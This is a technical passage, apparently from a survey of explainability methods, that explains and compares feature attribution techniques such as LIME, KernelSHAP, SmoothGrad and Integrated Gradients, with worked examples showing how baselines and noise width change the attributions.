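The switches let the explanation use features that people understand, even if the model works with something else. A text classifier may turn each word into hundreds of numbers, but LIME still produces one coefficient per word.

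Let $z_k$ be the $k$-th list of switches, with $z_{k,i} = 1$ if feature $i$ is on, and let $h(z_k)$ be the corresponding full input. LIME chooses the coefficients $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_k \pi_x(z_k)\Big(f\big(h(z_k)\big) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_{k,i}\Big)^2 + \Omega(w), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, h(z))^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The squared term is the error of the linear model on one altered input. The proximity kernel $\pi_x$ gives that error less weight as the distance $D$ from the original input grows. Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. The user chooses the kernel width $\sigma$, which sets how quickly the weight falls.

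The last term, $\Omega$, is a penalty that keeps the explanation short by ruling out any linear model with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients. Finding the best such model exactly is too slow, so LIME first selects $K$ features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. It then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a flaw in a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. In LIME's explanation of one prediction, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The classifier had learned an accident of the dataset, which anyone could check without LIME from the word counts in the training data. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism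 class.

The switches also limit what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No selection of superpixels can explain that prediction, because the tone belongs to the whole image. The coefficients can also vary between runs because the altered inputs are random. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

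In the running example, turning $x_1$ on or off gives it the value 2 or 0, and turning $x_2$ on or off gives it the value 1 or 0. The output is therefore

$$f(2z_1, z_2) = \min(2z_1, 1) + 0.5\,z_2 = z_1 + 0.5\,z_2.$$

The second equality holds because $z_1$ can only be 0 or 1. The model is additive in the switches, so a linear function fits it exactly. Without the regularisation penalty $\Omega$, LIME gives $(1, 0.5)$ whatever the weights are, as long as the sample is varied enough to determine the coefficients.

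LIME never evaluates the model at a value of $x_1$ between 0 and 2, so its samples don't reveal the kink at $x_1 = 1$. LIME is local in that it gives less weight to inputs with more features switched off. But even its smallest change to $x_1$ sets it to zero, so LIME's coefficient of 1 is compatible with a gradient of 0 at the same point.

### The Shapley value

For the redundant model $g$, the effect of adding a feature depends on what is already there. If $x_1$ goes from zero to its actual value first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ then adds nothing. In the other order, $x_2$ gets all the credit. The Shapley value averages each feature's effect over every order:

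$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\,\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(p - |S| - 1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, so the probability is the product of these two counts divided by the $p!$ possible orders.

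With two features there are only two orders:

| Order | Running example $f$ at $(2, 1)$ | Redundant model $g$ at $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | $x_1$ adds 1, $x_2$ adds 0.5 | $x_1$ adds 1, $x_2$ adds 0 |
| $x_2$ first | $x_2$ adds 0.5, $x_1$ adds 1 | $x_2$ adds 1, $x_1$ adds 0 |
| Average | $(1,\ 0.5)$ | $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ |

The order doesn't matter for $f$, because each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. For $g$, the amount each feature adds depends on the order, and averaging over the orders splits the output equally between the two features.

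The case for this particular average is that it follows from four conditions:

- The attributions add up to $v(\{1, \dots, p\}) - v(\varnothing)$, which is completeness.
- Features that make the same difference to every set of other features get equal attributions.
- A feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- If $v$ is a weighted sum of two simpler functions, the attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

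Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies all four conditions. The argument starts with a function that equals 1 if every feature in some set $T$ is present, and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ never change its value, so they get zero. Those inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal attributions, which must each be $1/|T|$ by completeness. Every $v$ with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ is a weighted sum of such functions in exactly one way, so the last condition determines all the attributions. For example, $g$ equals the function for $\{1\}$, plus the function for $\{2\}$, minus the function for $\{1,2\}$. The attributions are therefore $(1, 0) + (0, 1) - (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5)$.

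Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a different set of conditions. One of these, consistency, says that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the others, its attribution should not fall. Both proofs take $v$ as given. They show how to divide up the outputs once the analyst has decided what a missing feature means, but not how to make that decision. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$, and in practice approximate it with simpler replacements.

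### KernelSHAP

Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every subset of the features, about a million subsets for 20 features and a billion for 30. One way to reduce the computation is to draw random orders of the features and average a feature's contribution over them. This estimate is correct on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders.

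KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses regression instead. It fits LIME's linear model without the penalty and with a different weight for each list of switches:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{p - 1}{\binom{p}{|z|}\,|z|\,(p - |z|)}$$

Here $|z|$ is the number of switches that are on. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, and with every possible list included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The formula divides by zero when the switches are all on or all off, so the fit must match those two outputs exactly, which guarantees completeness.

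For $g$, the two perfect matches require $w_0 = 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The other two lists each have one switch on and an output of 1, and they have equal weight, so the fit minimises $(1 - w_1)^2 + (1 - w_2)^2$. The solution is $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$.

These weights are very different from LIME's. With ten features, an input that keeps only one feature has the same weight as an input that keeps nine, and 70 times the weight of an input that keeps five. LIME would give the input with only one feature very little weight. So although KernelSHAP explains a single prediction, it isn't local in LIME's sense.

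In practice KernelSHAP also works from a sample. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) tested the regression on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used 3 out of 100. The regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over random orders did. The credit given to nonlinear effects was quite different with the Shapley weights than with LIME's, so the choice of kernel can substantially change the attributions.

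An analyst can apply the weights by drawing every list equally often and weighting its error by $\pi$, or by drawing each list with a probability proportional to $\pi$ and weighting all errors equally. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that both methods lead to the same fit, so the definition of a perturbation distribution covers both frequency and weight.

### What the methods share

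Covert and colleagues describe 26 explanation methods, including all of those above, as combinations of three choices: how to remove features, which output to observe, and how to summarise each feature's influence. They treat the choices as independent and built more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

Removing a feature can mean replacing its value with another. Covert and colleagues require that the original value of a removed feature no longer affect the result. Some popular techniques do not meet this requirement. Blurring part of a photograph leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable. LIME's version for tabular data replaces a categorical value with a different one, so the replacement still depends on the original.

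The observed output is usually the prediction, but it can be the model's error relative to the true label. A feature that pushes a classifier toward the wrong label then gets a negative attribution, even though it raises the predicted probability. Attributions also depend on the scale of the output. Suppose a classifier's log-odds, which it converts into a probability, are $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and the input is $(1, 1)$. With zero as the replacement, occlusion on the log-odds gives $(2, 2)$, which accounts for the full 4 because the features are additive on that scale. They are partly redundant on the probability scale, so occlusion there gives only about 0.10 for each feature, although removing both lowers the probability by 0.48.

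The summary turns the outputs into one number per feature. Covert and colleagues show that LIME's regression, without its penalty, can reproduce several other summaries by changing the weights on the inputs. Weighting only the intact input and the inputs with one feature missing gives occlusion. Weighting every subset equally gives the Banzhaf value, and KernelSHAP's weights give the Shapley value.

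| Method | How it summarises the outputs | $f$ at $(2, 1)$ | $g$ at $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Drop when one feature is missing | $(1,\ 0.5)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ |
| RISE, keeping each feature half the time | Average output when the feature is present | $(1.25,\ 1)$ | $(1,\ 1)$ |
| LIME without regularisation | Linear fit, weighted toward the intact input | $(1,\ 0.5)$ | Between $(0,\ 0)$ and $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, depending on kernel width |
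| Shapley value, KernelSHAP | Average change over all orders | $(1,\ 0.5)$ | $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ |

The Banzhaf and Shapley values agree for two features but not always for more. For $\min(x_1 + x_2 + x_3, 1)$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, a feature changes the output only if both of the others are absent. This holds for one of the four subsets of the other two features, so each Banzhaf value is 1/4 and the three sum to 3/4. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so each Shapley value is 1/3 and the three sum to 1.

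Covert and colleagues argue that the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation because it accounts for interactions and divides up the whole change in output, though they accept that the best summary may depend on the use. Two of them invented SHAP, so their preference is not surprising. Their argument is reasonable for someone who wants to divide up credit, but less so for the applicant who wants to know whether one change would be enough. It also concerns only the summary, so two analysts can compute exact Shapley values for the same prediction and still disagree if one replaces a missing income with zero and the other uses the average.

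## What do gradient and perturbation methods have in common?

Although gradient methods take infinitesimal steps and perturbation methods replace whole features, many methods of both kinds can be described as fitting a linear model to $f$ over a set of altered inputs and using its weights as the attribution. Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju developed this description in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* and applied it to eight methods. In their account, the methods differ only in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the linear model's error.

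### Local function approximation

The idea generalises LIME, which fits a surrogate explicitly. An analyst chooses a class of simple models $\mathcal{S}$, a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ of random noise $\xi$, an operation that combines the noise with $x$ to give an altered input $x_\xi$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures the surrogate's error. The operation is usually addition or multiplication. The explanation is the surrogate with the smallest expected loss:

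$$s^* = \arg\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, s, x, \xi)$$

Han and colleagues call this local function approximation. They require the expected loss to be zero exactly when the surrogate and the model agree on every altered input, so that a wrong surrogate can't reach zero loss.

LIME's squared error compares outputs. For gradient methods, Han and colleagues use a gradient-matching loss, which compares slopes with respect to the noise:

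$$\ell_{gm}(f, s, x, \xi) = \big\|\nabla_\xi f(x_\xi) - \nabla_\xi s(x_\xi)\big\|^2$$

Two functions with the same slopes throughout a connected neighbourhood can differ only by a constant. The loss therefore meets the requirement up to a constant, which doesn't affect the weights.

The table lists the eight methods with zero as the baseline, and their attributions for the running example $f = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$ at $(2, 1)$. C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features.

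| Method | Altered inputs | Loss | Attribution at $(2, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | $x + \xi$, Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$ | Gradient matching | $(0.16,\ 0.5)$ |
| C-LIME | $x + \xi$, Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$ | Squared error | $(0.16,\ 0.5)$ |
| Gradient | $x + \xi$, Gaussian noise with $\sigma \to 0$ | Gradient matching | $(0,\ 0.5)$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $\alpha x$, with $\alpha$ uniform from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching | $(1,\ 0.5)$ |
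| Gradient times input | $\alpha x$, with $\alpha$ uniform from $a$ to 1 and $a \to 1$ | Gradient matching | $(0,\ 0.5)$ |
| LIME without its penalty | Random features set to zero, with LIME's kernel | Squared error | $(1,\ 0.5)$ |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with the Shapley kernel | Squared error | $(1,\ 0.5)$ |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Squared error on the drop in output | $(1,\ 0.5)$ |

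### Adding noise

SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input, so the slope with respect to the noise is the slope with respect to the features. A linear surrogate $s(x) = w_0 + w \cdot x$ has the gradient $w$ everywhere. The expected gradient-matching loss is therefore

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla f(x + \xi) - w\big\|^2.$$

Let $m = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x + \xi)]$ be the mean gradient. Adding and subtracting $m$ inside the norm gives

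$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla f(x + \xi) - m\big\|^2 + \|m - w\|^2 + 2\,(m - w) \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \xi) - m\big].$$

The last term is zero by the definition of $m$, and the first doesn't depend on $w$. The loss is therefore smallest when $w = m$, which is the mean gradient that SmoothGrad estimates. The same algebra works for an average over $n$ noisy copies, so the two calculations agree exactly if they use the same copies.

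As $\sigma$ shrinks, the noisy copies move closer to $x$, and the mean gradient approaches the plain gradient if the gradient is continuous there. In the running example, the weight of $x_1$ falls from 0.16 at $\sigma = 1$ to 0.02 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and to 0 in the limit. This convergence can fail at a kink, where the derivative doesn't exist. If $x_1$ were exactly 1, half of the noisy copies would fall on the sloping side however small the noise was, and SmoothGrad would give 0.5.

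Any method that averages signed gradients counts as approximating $f$ in this sense, because the mean of any set of numbers minimises the average squared distance to them. A SmoothGrad map shows the best weights but not the error that remains after choosing them, which is the variance of the gradient over the neighbourhood. In the running example with $\sigma = 1$, this error is about 0.13. It all comes from $x_1$, whose slope is 1 for 16% of the noisy copies and 0 for the rest, so its weight of 0.16 is not the slope at any of them.

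### Multiplying by noise

For Integrated Gradients, each feature has its own multiplier $\xi_i$, and all the multipliers take the same random value $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to one multiplier is

$$\frac{\partial f(\xi \odot x)}{\partial \xi_i} = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x).$$

The best weight is again the mean, $x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\, d\alpha$, which is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. The factor $x_i$ appears because the surrogate measures change per unit of the multiplier, and one unit moves the feature from zero to its actual value.

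Han and colleagues note that, for a linear model, methods that add noise return the model's weights, which are rates, whereas methods that multiply by noise return each weight times its input, which is an amount. In Ancona and colleagues' investment example, these attributions are $(1.05, 10)$ and $(105{,}000,\ 10{,}000)$ respectively, which rank the two inputs in opposite orders.

Restricting $\alpha$ to values between $a$ and 1 turns Integrated Gradients into gradient times input as $a$ approaches 1. In the running example, the attribution of $x_1$ is 1 when $a = 0$ and 0.67 when $a = 0.25$. It is 0 once $a$ reaches 0.5, because the path no longer includes the part where $x_1$ affects the output.

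Integrated Gradients must scale all features by the same multiplier. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, it gives attributions of $(1, 0)$. Drawing a separate multiplier for each feature would average the gradient over a rectangle instead of a line and give $(5/6,\ 1/2)$, which sums to $4/3$ although the output is 1.

If the multipliers $\xi$ can only be 0 or 1, there are no slopes to match, so the methods compare outputs. The loss becomes $\big(f(\xi \odot x) - s(\xi)\big)^2$, which is the error in LIME's regression. Drawing $\xi$ with probabilities proportional to LIME's weights gives LIME without its penalty, and using the Shapley weights gives KernelSHAP. This correspondence follows mostly from the definitions, since both methods already fit a surrogate $s$. KernelSHAP also requires the surrogate to match the model exactly when every feature is on and when every feature is off. These two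 conditions must be imposed separately, because their weights are infinite and can't be part of a probability distribution.

Occlusion needs more adjustment. The noise selects one feature, and the surrogate predicts how much the output drops when that feature is set to zero, rather than the output itself. Each feature has one weight and one drop, so setting each weight equal to its drop always gives a perfect fit. But we can learn little from this fit about other inputs. For the redundant model $g$, the error is zero even though occlusion misses the effect of removing both features.

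### Getting SmoothGrad from a regression

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge to the same attribution, although C-LIME never computes a gradient.

C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the features, runs the model on the noisy copies, and fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs. It has no on/off switches, penalty or proximity kernel. It doesn't need the kernel because Gaussian noise already produces more inputs near $x$ than far away.

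With one feature, the slope of a regression line is the covariance of the input and output divided by the variance of the input. Let $a$ be a noisy copy of $x$, with Gaussian density $p$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The density satisfies $p'(a) = -(a - x)\,p(a)/\sigma^2$, so integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(a)] = \int f'(a)\,p(a)\,da = -\int f(a)\,p'(a)\,da = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a - x) f(a)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, f(a))}{\sigma^2}.$$

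SmoothGrad and C-LIME have the same expected attribution, by Stein's lemma. With several features and a noise covariance matrix $\Sigma$, both attributions equal $\Sigma^{-1}\operatorname{cov}(a, f(a))$.

The equivalence between C-LIME and SmoothGrad requires continuous features and the same Gaussian noise for both methods, with an invertible covariance matrix. Agarwal and colleagues also require the derivatives to exist almost everywhere and have finite expectations, but this isn't enough, because integration by parts fails if the function jumps. Suppose a model outputs 1 when its single input is positive and 0 otherwise. At $x = 0$ with $\sigma = 1$, C-LIME gives a slope of about 0.40, while SmoothGrad gives 0 because the function is flat on both sides of the jump. The equivalence therefore doesn't extend to decision trees, which people use perturbation methods to explain.

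The noise also has to be Gaussian. If $x_1$ in the running example varied uniformly between $-1$ and 5, SmoothGrad would give it 0.33 and the regression 0.26. Regression on uniform noise gives more weight to slopes near the middle of the range, whereas SmoothGrad weights all slopes equally.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on small neural networks trained on simulated data, Polish company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. They removed the categorical features to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The average distance between the SmoothGrad and C-LIME attributions fell as the number of noisy copies increased, and the two were nearly the same with about 100 copies. These datasets had at most 15 features, so images may need many more copies. The number of copies required by their theoretical guarantees grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, and slightly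 faster than the number of features for C-LIME. This makes sense because SmoothGrad gets a slope for every feature from each copy, while C-LIME gets only the model's output, a single number.

Because of this equivalence, an analyst without access to a model's gradients can still estimate SmoothGrad from its outputs, and a proof about one method also applies to the other. Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad's expected attribution changes only gradually as $x$ changes, provided that the model's gradient is bounded, and conclude that the same holds for C-LIME. Adding a penalty on the squared size of C-LIME's weights breaks the exact equality, but if the noise is independent with the same variance for every feature, the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.

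### How far do the equivalences hold?

Han and colleagues compared the versions of seven methods derived from their framework with the implementations in Captum, a library from Meta. They used 100 test points from each of two datasets, one on life expectancy and one on home-equity loans. Each Captum implementation's attributions were closest to those from the corresponding derived version, which is good evidence that the derivations describe the software people use.

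They also found that Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion gave similar attributions for the life-expectancy model. All five methods agree exactly on a linear model with a zero baseline, and the network may have been close to linear, since its mean squared error on the test data was $8.2 \times 10^{-5}$, compared with $9.8 \times 10^{-5}$ for a linear regression. This finding may therefore not generalise. In the running example, where $x_1$ saturates, gradient times input disagrees with the other four.

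Two procedures with the same expected attribution can also behave very differently when samples are limited. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows this for the common image version of LIME, which penalises large coefficients. With 20 superpixels and the default kernel width, an image with half of its superpixels missing has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. An image with one missing has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and only about 2 in 100,000 random samples have at most one missing. The data therefore have little influence, and the penalty pulls the coefficients toward zero. For one photograph, two runs with 16,384 samples each gave explanations whose overlap was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

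To fix this, Tan and colleagues draw the samples in proportion to their weights, instead of drawing them uniformly and weighting them afterwards. They prove that this converges to the same limit with far fewer samples when there is a penalty. They also treat LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient as one regression with different sampling distributions, which independently supports part of Han and colleagues' unification.

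A more basic difficulty is that five of the eight methods don't meet Han and colleagues' own definition when features are continuous. The definition requires the model and the surrogate to take the same inputs. LIME uses a surrogate with on/off inputs for a model with continuous inputs, which Han and colleagues say "is not true function approximation". KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input have the same problem, because their surrogates take the multipliers as inputs instead of the feature values.

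We can resolve the mismatch by defining a function, $F(\xi) = f(\xi \odot x)$, which takes the multipliers as its inputs. The surrogates then approximate $F$ (or, for occlusion, drops in $F$). But $F$ describes only how the bank's credit model behaves as one applicant's values move toward the baseline, so it depends on the applicant and the baseline as well as the model. Han and colleagues instead suggest changing the loss so that the surrogate takes the altered feature values. Integrated Gradients would then become the average gradient along the path, without the multiplication by the input, and would no longer satisfy completeness.

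In this framework, an approximation is local if it starts from $x$, even if most of the altered inputs are far from it. LIME's altered inputs are the corners of a box with $x$ at one corner and the baseline at the opposite one. With a zero baseline and half of the features off, the typical distance from $x$ is about $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.7$ times the length of $x$, and Tan and colleagues measured about the same distance on photographs. LIME also never tests what happens when a feature moves away from the baseline. Han and colleagues prove that a surrogate that fits well on one neighbourhood can fit badly on another.

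### Methods that do not fit

The framework covers many attribution methods but not all, and DeepLIFT is the clearest exception. When the best surrogate is unique, it depends only on the function $f$, the neighbourhood and the loss, so two networks that compute the same function must get the same attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule can give such networks different attributions, so no choice of neighbourhood and loss can reproduce the rule in general. Han and colleagues exclude layer-wise relevance propagation for the same reason.

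These methods can still give the same result as one of the eight on particular networks. In a ReLU network without constant terms, and with a zero baseline, the Rescale rule and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation both reduce to gradient times input. Integrated Gradients does too, because scaling the input of such a network by a positive number scales the output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to $x$.

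Guided backpropagation passes gradients backward through the network but replaces negative values with zero at each ReLU. Han and colleagues exclude it partly because earlier theoretical work found that its maps largely reconstruct the input image, regardless of the network's decision. They also exclude Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps in a late layer by their average gradients and combines them into a coarse heatmap, because they classify it as model-independent. A simpler reason to exclude Grad-CAM is that its definition uses a particular internal layer, which the function $f$ alone doesn't specify. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) also leaves out Grad-CAM, along with DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, on the grounds that they perturb the function rather than the input.

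The framework also excludes methods that discard the gradient's sign, because non-negative weights can't match a model whose output falls as a feature rises. It covers the signed gradient, but not Simonyan and colleagues' original maps, which use absolute values.

Other unifications cover some of the same methods but describe them differently. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) expand a smooth model around the baseline and separate the effects of individual features from those of combinations. Consider a classifier whose score for "study room" is $3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$, with all three objects present. The Shapley value assigns the book its own effect of 3 plus a third of the interaction, or 3.67 in total, while occlusion assigns it the whole interaction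 as well, or 5. Deng and colleagues write fourteen methods, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, as different ways of dividing these effects among the features. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that for sufficiently smooth models, any method that satisfies three common axioms equals gradient times input plus a remainder.

There are several unifications, which suggests that no single one identifies what attribution essentially is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* classifies methods by five choices: what a missing feature means, the baseline, the path, the perturbation distribution, and the rule for passing a quantity back through a network. In Han and colleagues' local function approximation, the neighbourhood covers most of what the first four choices specify, but the fifth defines DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Local function approximation seems the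 most useful scheme for studying how perturbations affect attributions, because it states the perturbation distribution explicitly.

### Training data and model components

Researchers attribute a model's output to training examples and to internal components such as individual neurons, as well as to input features. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that all three kinds of attribution rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations.

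Methods that attribute a model's output to training examples or model components often closely parallel feature attribution methods. Leave-one-out attribution removes one training example, retrains the model and records the change in output, much as occlusion removes a feature and records the change. Datamodels trains models on different subsets of the data and fits a linear model that predicts their outputs from which examples were included, much as LIME fits one to predict outputs from which superpixels are present. For components, attribution patching multiplies a gradient by the difference between two activations to estimate the effect of swapping one for the other. This is like gradient times input, with a second activation in place of the zero baseline.

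These parallels could help researchers transfer methods between fields, but they don't extend Han and colleagues' theorems. Zhang and colleagues only hypothesize that function approximation applies to training data and components, and they acknowledge that some methods in each field don't fit their three categories.

Removing a feature or a neuron usually requires a replacement, which the analyst has to choose. Removing a training example does not, because a developer can train the model without it, although retraining takes a lot of compute and its result can vary with the random seed.

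## How much does an attribution depend on the chosen perturbation?

For one model and one input, the choice of perturbation can change the size of an attribution, its sign and the ranking of the features. The model $f$ and the input $x$ do not determine that choice, so an attribution is a function $\phi(f, x, P)$, where $P$ is the perturbation distribution, including any baseline. This is the basis of the main criticism of feature attribution, that an attribution reflects the analyst's choice of $P$ as well as the model and so should not be read as a fact about the model alone.

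A linear model shows how much freedom the analyst has. If $f(x) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i$ and the baseline is $b$, then occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i).$$

A feature with a weight of zero gets an attribution of zero whatever its baseline $b_i$. For any other feature, the analyst can produce any attribution by changing $b_i$. The model determines how quickly the attribution changes with $b_i$, but not its value.

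*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and traces many disagreements between methods to mathematical choices that users rarely see. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods also differed in how they summarised the model's outputs, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the perturbation alone. To measure that effect, we need to keep the method the same and change one part of the perturbation at a time.

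### The replacement value

In the running example, $f = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, occlusion gives attributions of $(1, 0.5)$ when it replaces each feature with zero. Suppose it instead replaces each feature with its dataset average, 1.5 for $x_1$ and 1.2 for $x_2$. Replacing $x_1 = 2$ with 1.5 leaves the first term at 1, so $x_1$ gets 0. Replacing $x_2 = 1$ with 1.2 raises the output from 1.5 to 1.6, so $x_2$ gets $-0.1$. Switching from zeros to averages therefore reduces the attribution of $x_1$, previously the more important feature, to zero and makes the attribution of $x_2$ negative.

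Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same two results as occlusion with these baselines, so a more elaborate summary doesn't resolve the disagreement. Both analysts are right about the comparison they made. $x_1$ accounts for most of the output relative to zero but none of it relative to the average, because the average is already past the point where $x_1$ stops affecting the output.

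Integrated Gradients also gives zero attribution to any feature whose value equals its baseline value, because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is then zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, illustrate this with a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's level were 0, which would be fatal, a zero baseline would give blood sugar an attribution of 0. Similarly, a black baseline gives zero attribution to the black parts of a killer whale in a photograph, and a baseline of any other constant colour does the same to pixels of that colour. Occlusion with a black square also gives black regions zero attribution, since covering them changes nothing.

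Sturmfels and colleagues examined four alternatives on an image classifier, and each had its own bias:

- The valid image farthest from the original never matches it at any pixel, but it contains so much information about the original that it hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy favours fine detail, because blurring barely changes smooth areas.
- An image of uniform random noise will match some pixels by chance and hide those.
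- Gaussian noise centred on the image can also match pixels by chance, and requires the analyst to choose the amount of noise.

They did not identify a best baseline. Completeness can't decide the matter either, because Integrated Gradients satisfies it for every baseline.

One response is to average over many baselines. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) describes expected gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a dataset, so that no single colour is unimportant by definition. In the running example, averaging over $(0, 0)$ and $(1.5, 1.2)$ with equal weight gives $(0.5, 0.2)$. But the analyst now has to choose a distribution instead of a point, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this only postpones the problem. The weights also matter, since the attribution of $x_2$ is negative if the zero baseline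 has less than a sixth of the weight and positive if it has more. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues against equal weights because some baselines are more informative than others, and proposes weighting them by an estimate of their quality. That may improve the average, but the analyst then also has to choose how to estimate quality.

The baseline also determines which parts of the model a path crosses. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) tested two baselines for the same sample on simulated data with a known class boundary. With one baseline, Integrated Gradients gave only positive scores. With the other, the gradients reflected different segments of the decision boundary, which, according to the paper, corrupted the attributions.

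### The meaning of zero

A fixed convention, such as always using zero, does not settle the choice, because zero can mean different things in different encodings of the same data. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same digits with values from $-1$ to 0. A unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$ before its nonlinearity. If every input becomes $x + m$, replacing $b$ with $b - w \cdot m$ cancels the shift. The two networks therefore have the same weights, predictions and gradients.

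Gradient times input still gave different maps for the two networks. So did Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which is black in both. But when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the checkerboard appeared in the maps for every Integrated Gradients baseline they tried. They also used a drawing of a cat to design a shift that would force gradient times input toward an attribution they had picked in advance.

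Routine preprocessing can also cause this problem. Developers often subtract each feature's average before training. In the running example, the input $(2, 1)$ then becomes $(0.5, -0.2)$, and a zero stands for the feature's average. An analyst who replaces features with zero gets attributions of $(0, -0.1)$ from this version of the model and $(1, 0.5)$ from the original, although the two make identical predictions.

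These results are stronger evidence against the conventions than against Integrated Gradients. If the analyst shifts the baseline along with the input, the difference $x - x'$ and the gradients along the path stay the same, so the attribution does too. The sensible precaution is to define a baseline by what it represents, such as a black picture or an average applicant, and then encode it the same way as the input.

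### The width of the neighbourhood

Some methods need a width instead of a baseline. In the running example, SmoothGrad's attribution for $x_1$ rises from about 0.02 to 0.16 to 0.31 as the standard deviation of the noise goes from 0.5 to 1 to 2, while $x_2$ always gets 0.5. So $x_2$ appears to matter 22 times as much as $x_1$ when the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 1.6 times as much when it is 2. The ranking never changes here, because at most half of the noisy copies can fall in the region where $x_1$ affects the output.

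A different method can reverse the ranking through width alone. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, modify LIME for images so that it fades features partway toward the baseline instead of switching them off. It multiplies each feature by a random number between $1 - \sigma$ and 1, then fits a linear model to the outputs. Applied to the running example with a zero baseline and no limit on the number of features, this procedure gives:

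| Width $\sigma$ | Range of $x_1$ | Attribution at $(2, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 2 | $(0,\ 0.5)$ |
| 0.75 | 0.5 to 2 | $(0.52,\ 0.5)$ |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | $(1,\ 0.5)$ |

At the narrowest width, $x_1$ stays in the flat part of the function. The attribution matches the one from Integrated Gradients at the widest width.

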